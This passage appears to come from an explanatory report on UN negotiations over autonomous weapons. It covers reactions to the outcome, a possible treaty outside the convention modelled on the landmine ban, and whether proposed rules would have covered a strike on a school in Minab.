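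The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". But she acknowledged that the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to the Greek site InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

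Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try to negotiate it outside the convention. In the 1990s, governments dissatisfied with the convention's weak rules on landmines agreed a separate ban. The United States and Russia never joined, although the United States later restricted its own use of such mines for some years. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way would not bind the countries that most need to accept it, but it might make these weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

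No such treaty would clearly have covered the Minab strike. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but the target in Minab was a school building, and people approved it. The deleted requirement to check targets identified by AI comes closest to covering the strike. But analysts, not AI, probably labeled the school as military, and several groups of people reviewed that label. The requirement would have helped only if it had covered targets from any source and had required the check to use recent evidence of what the building was.
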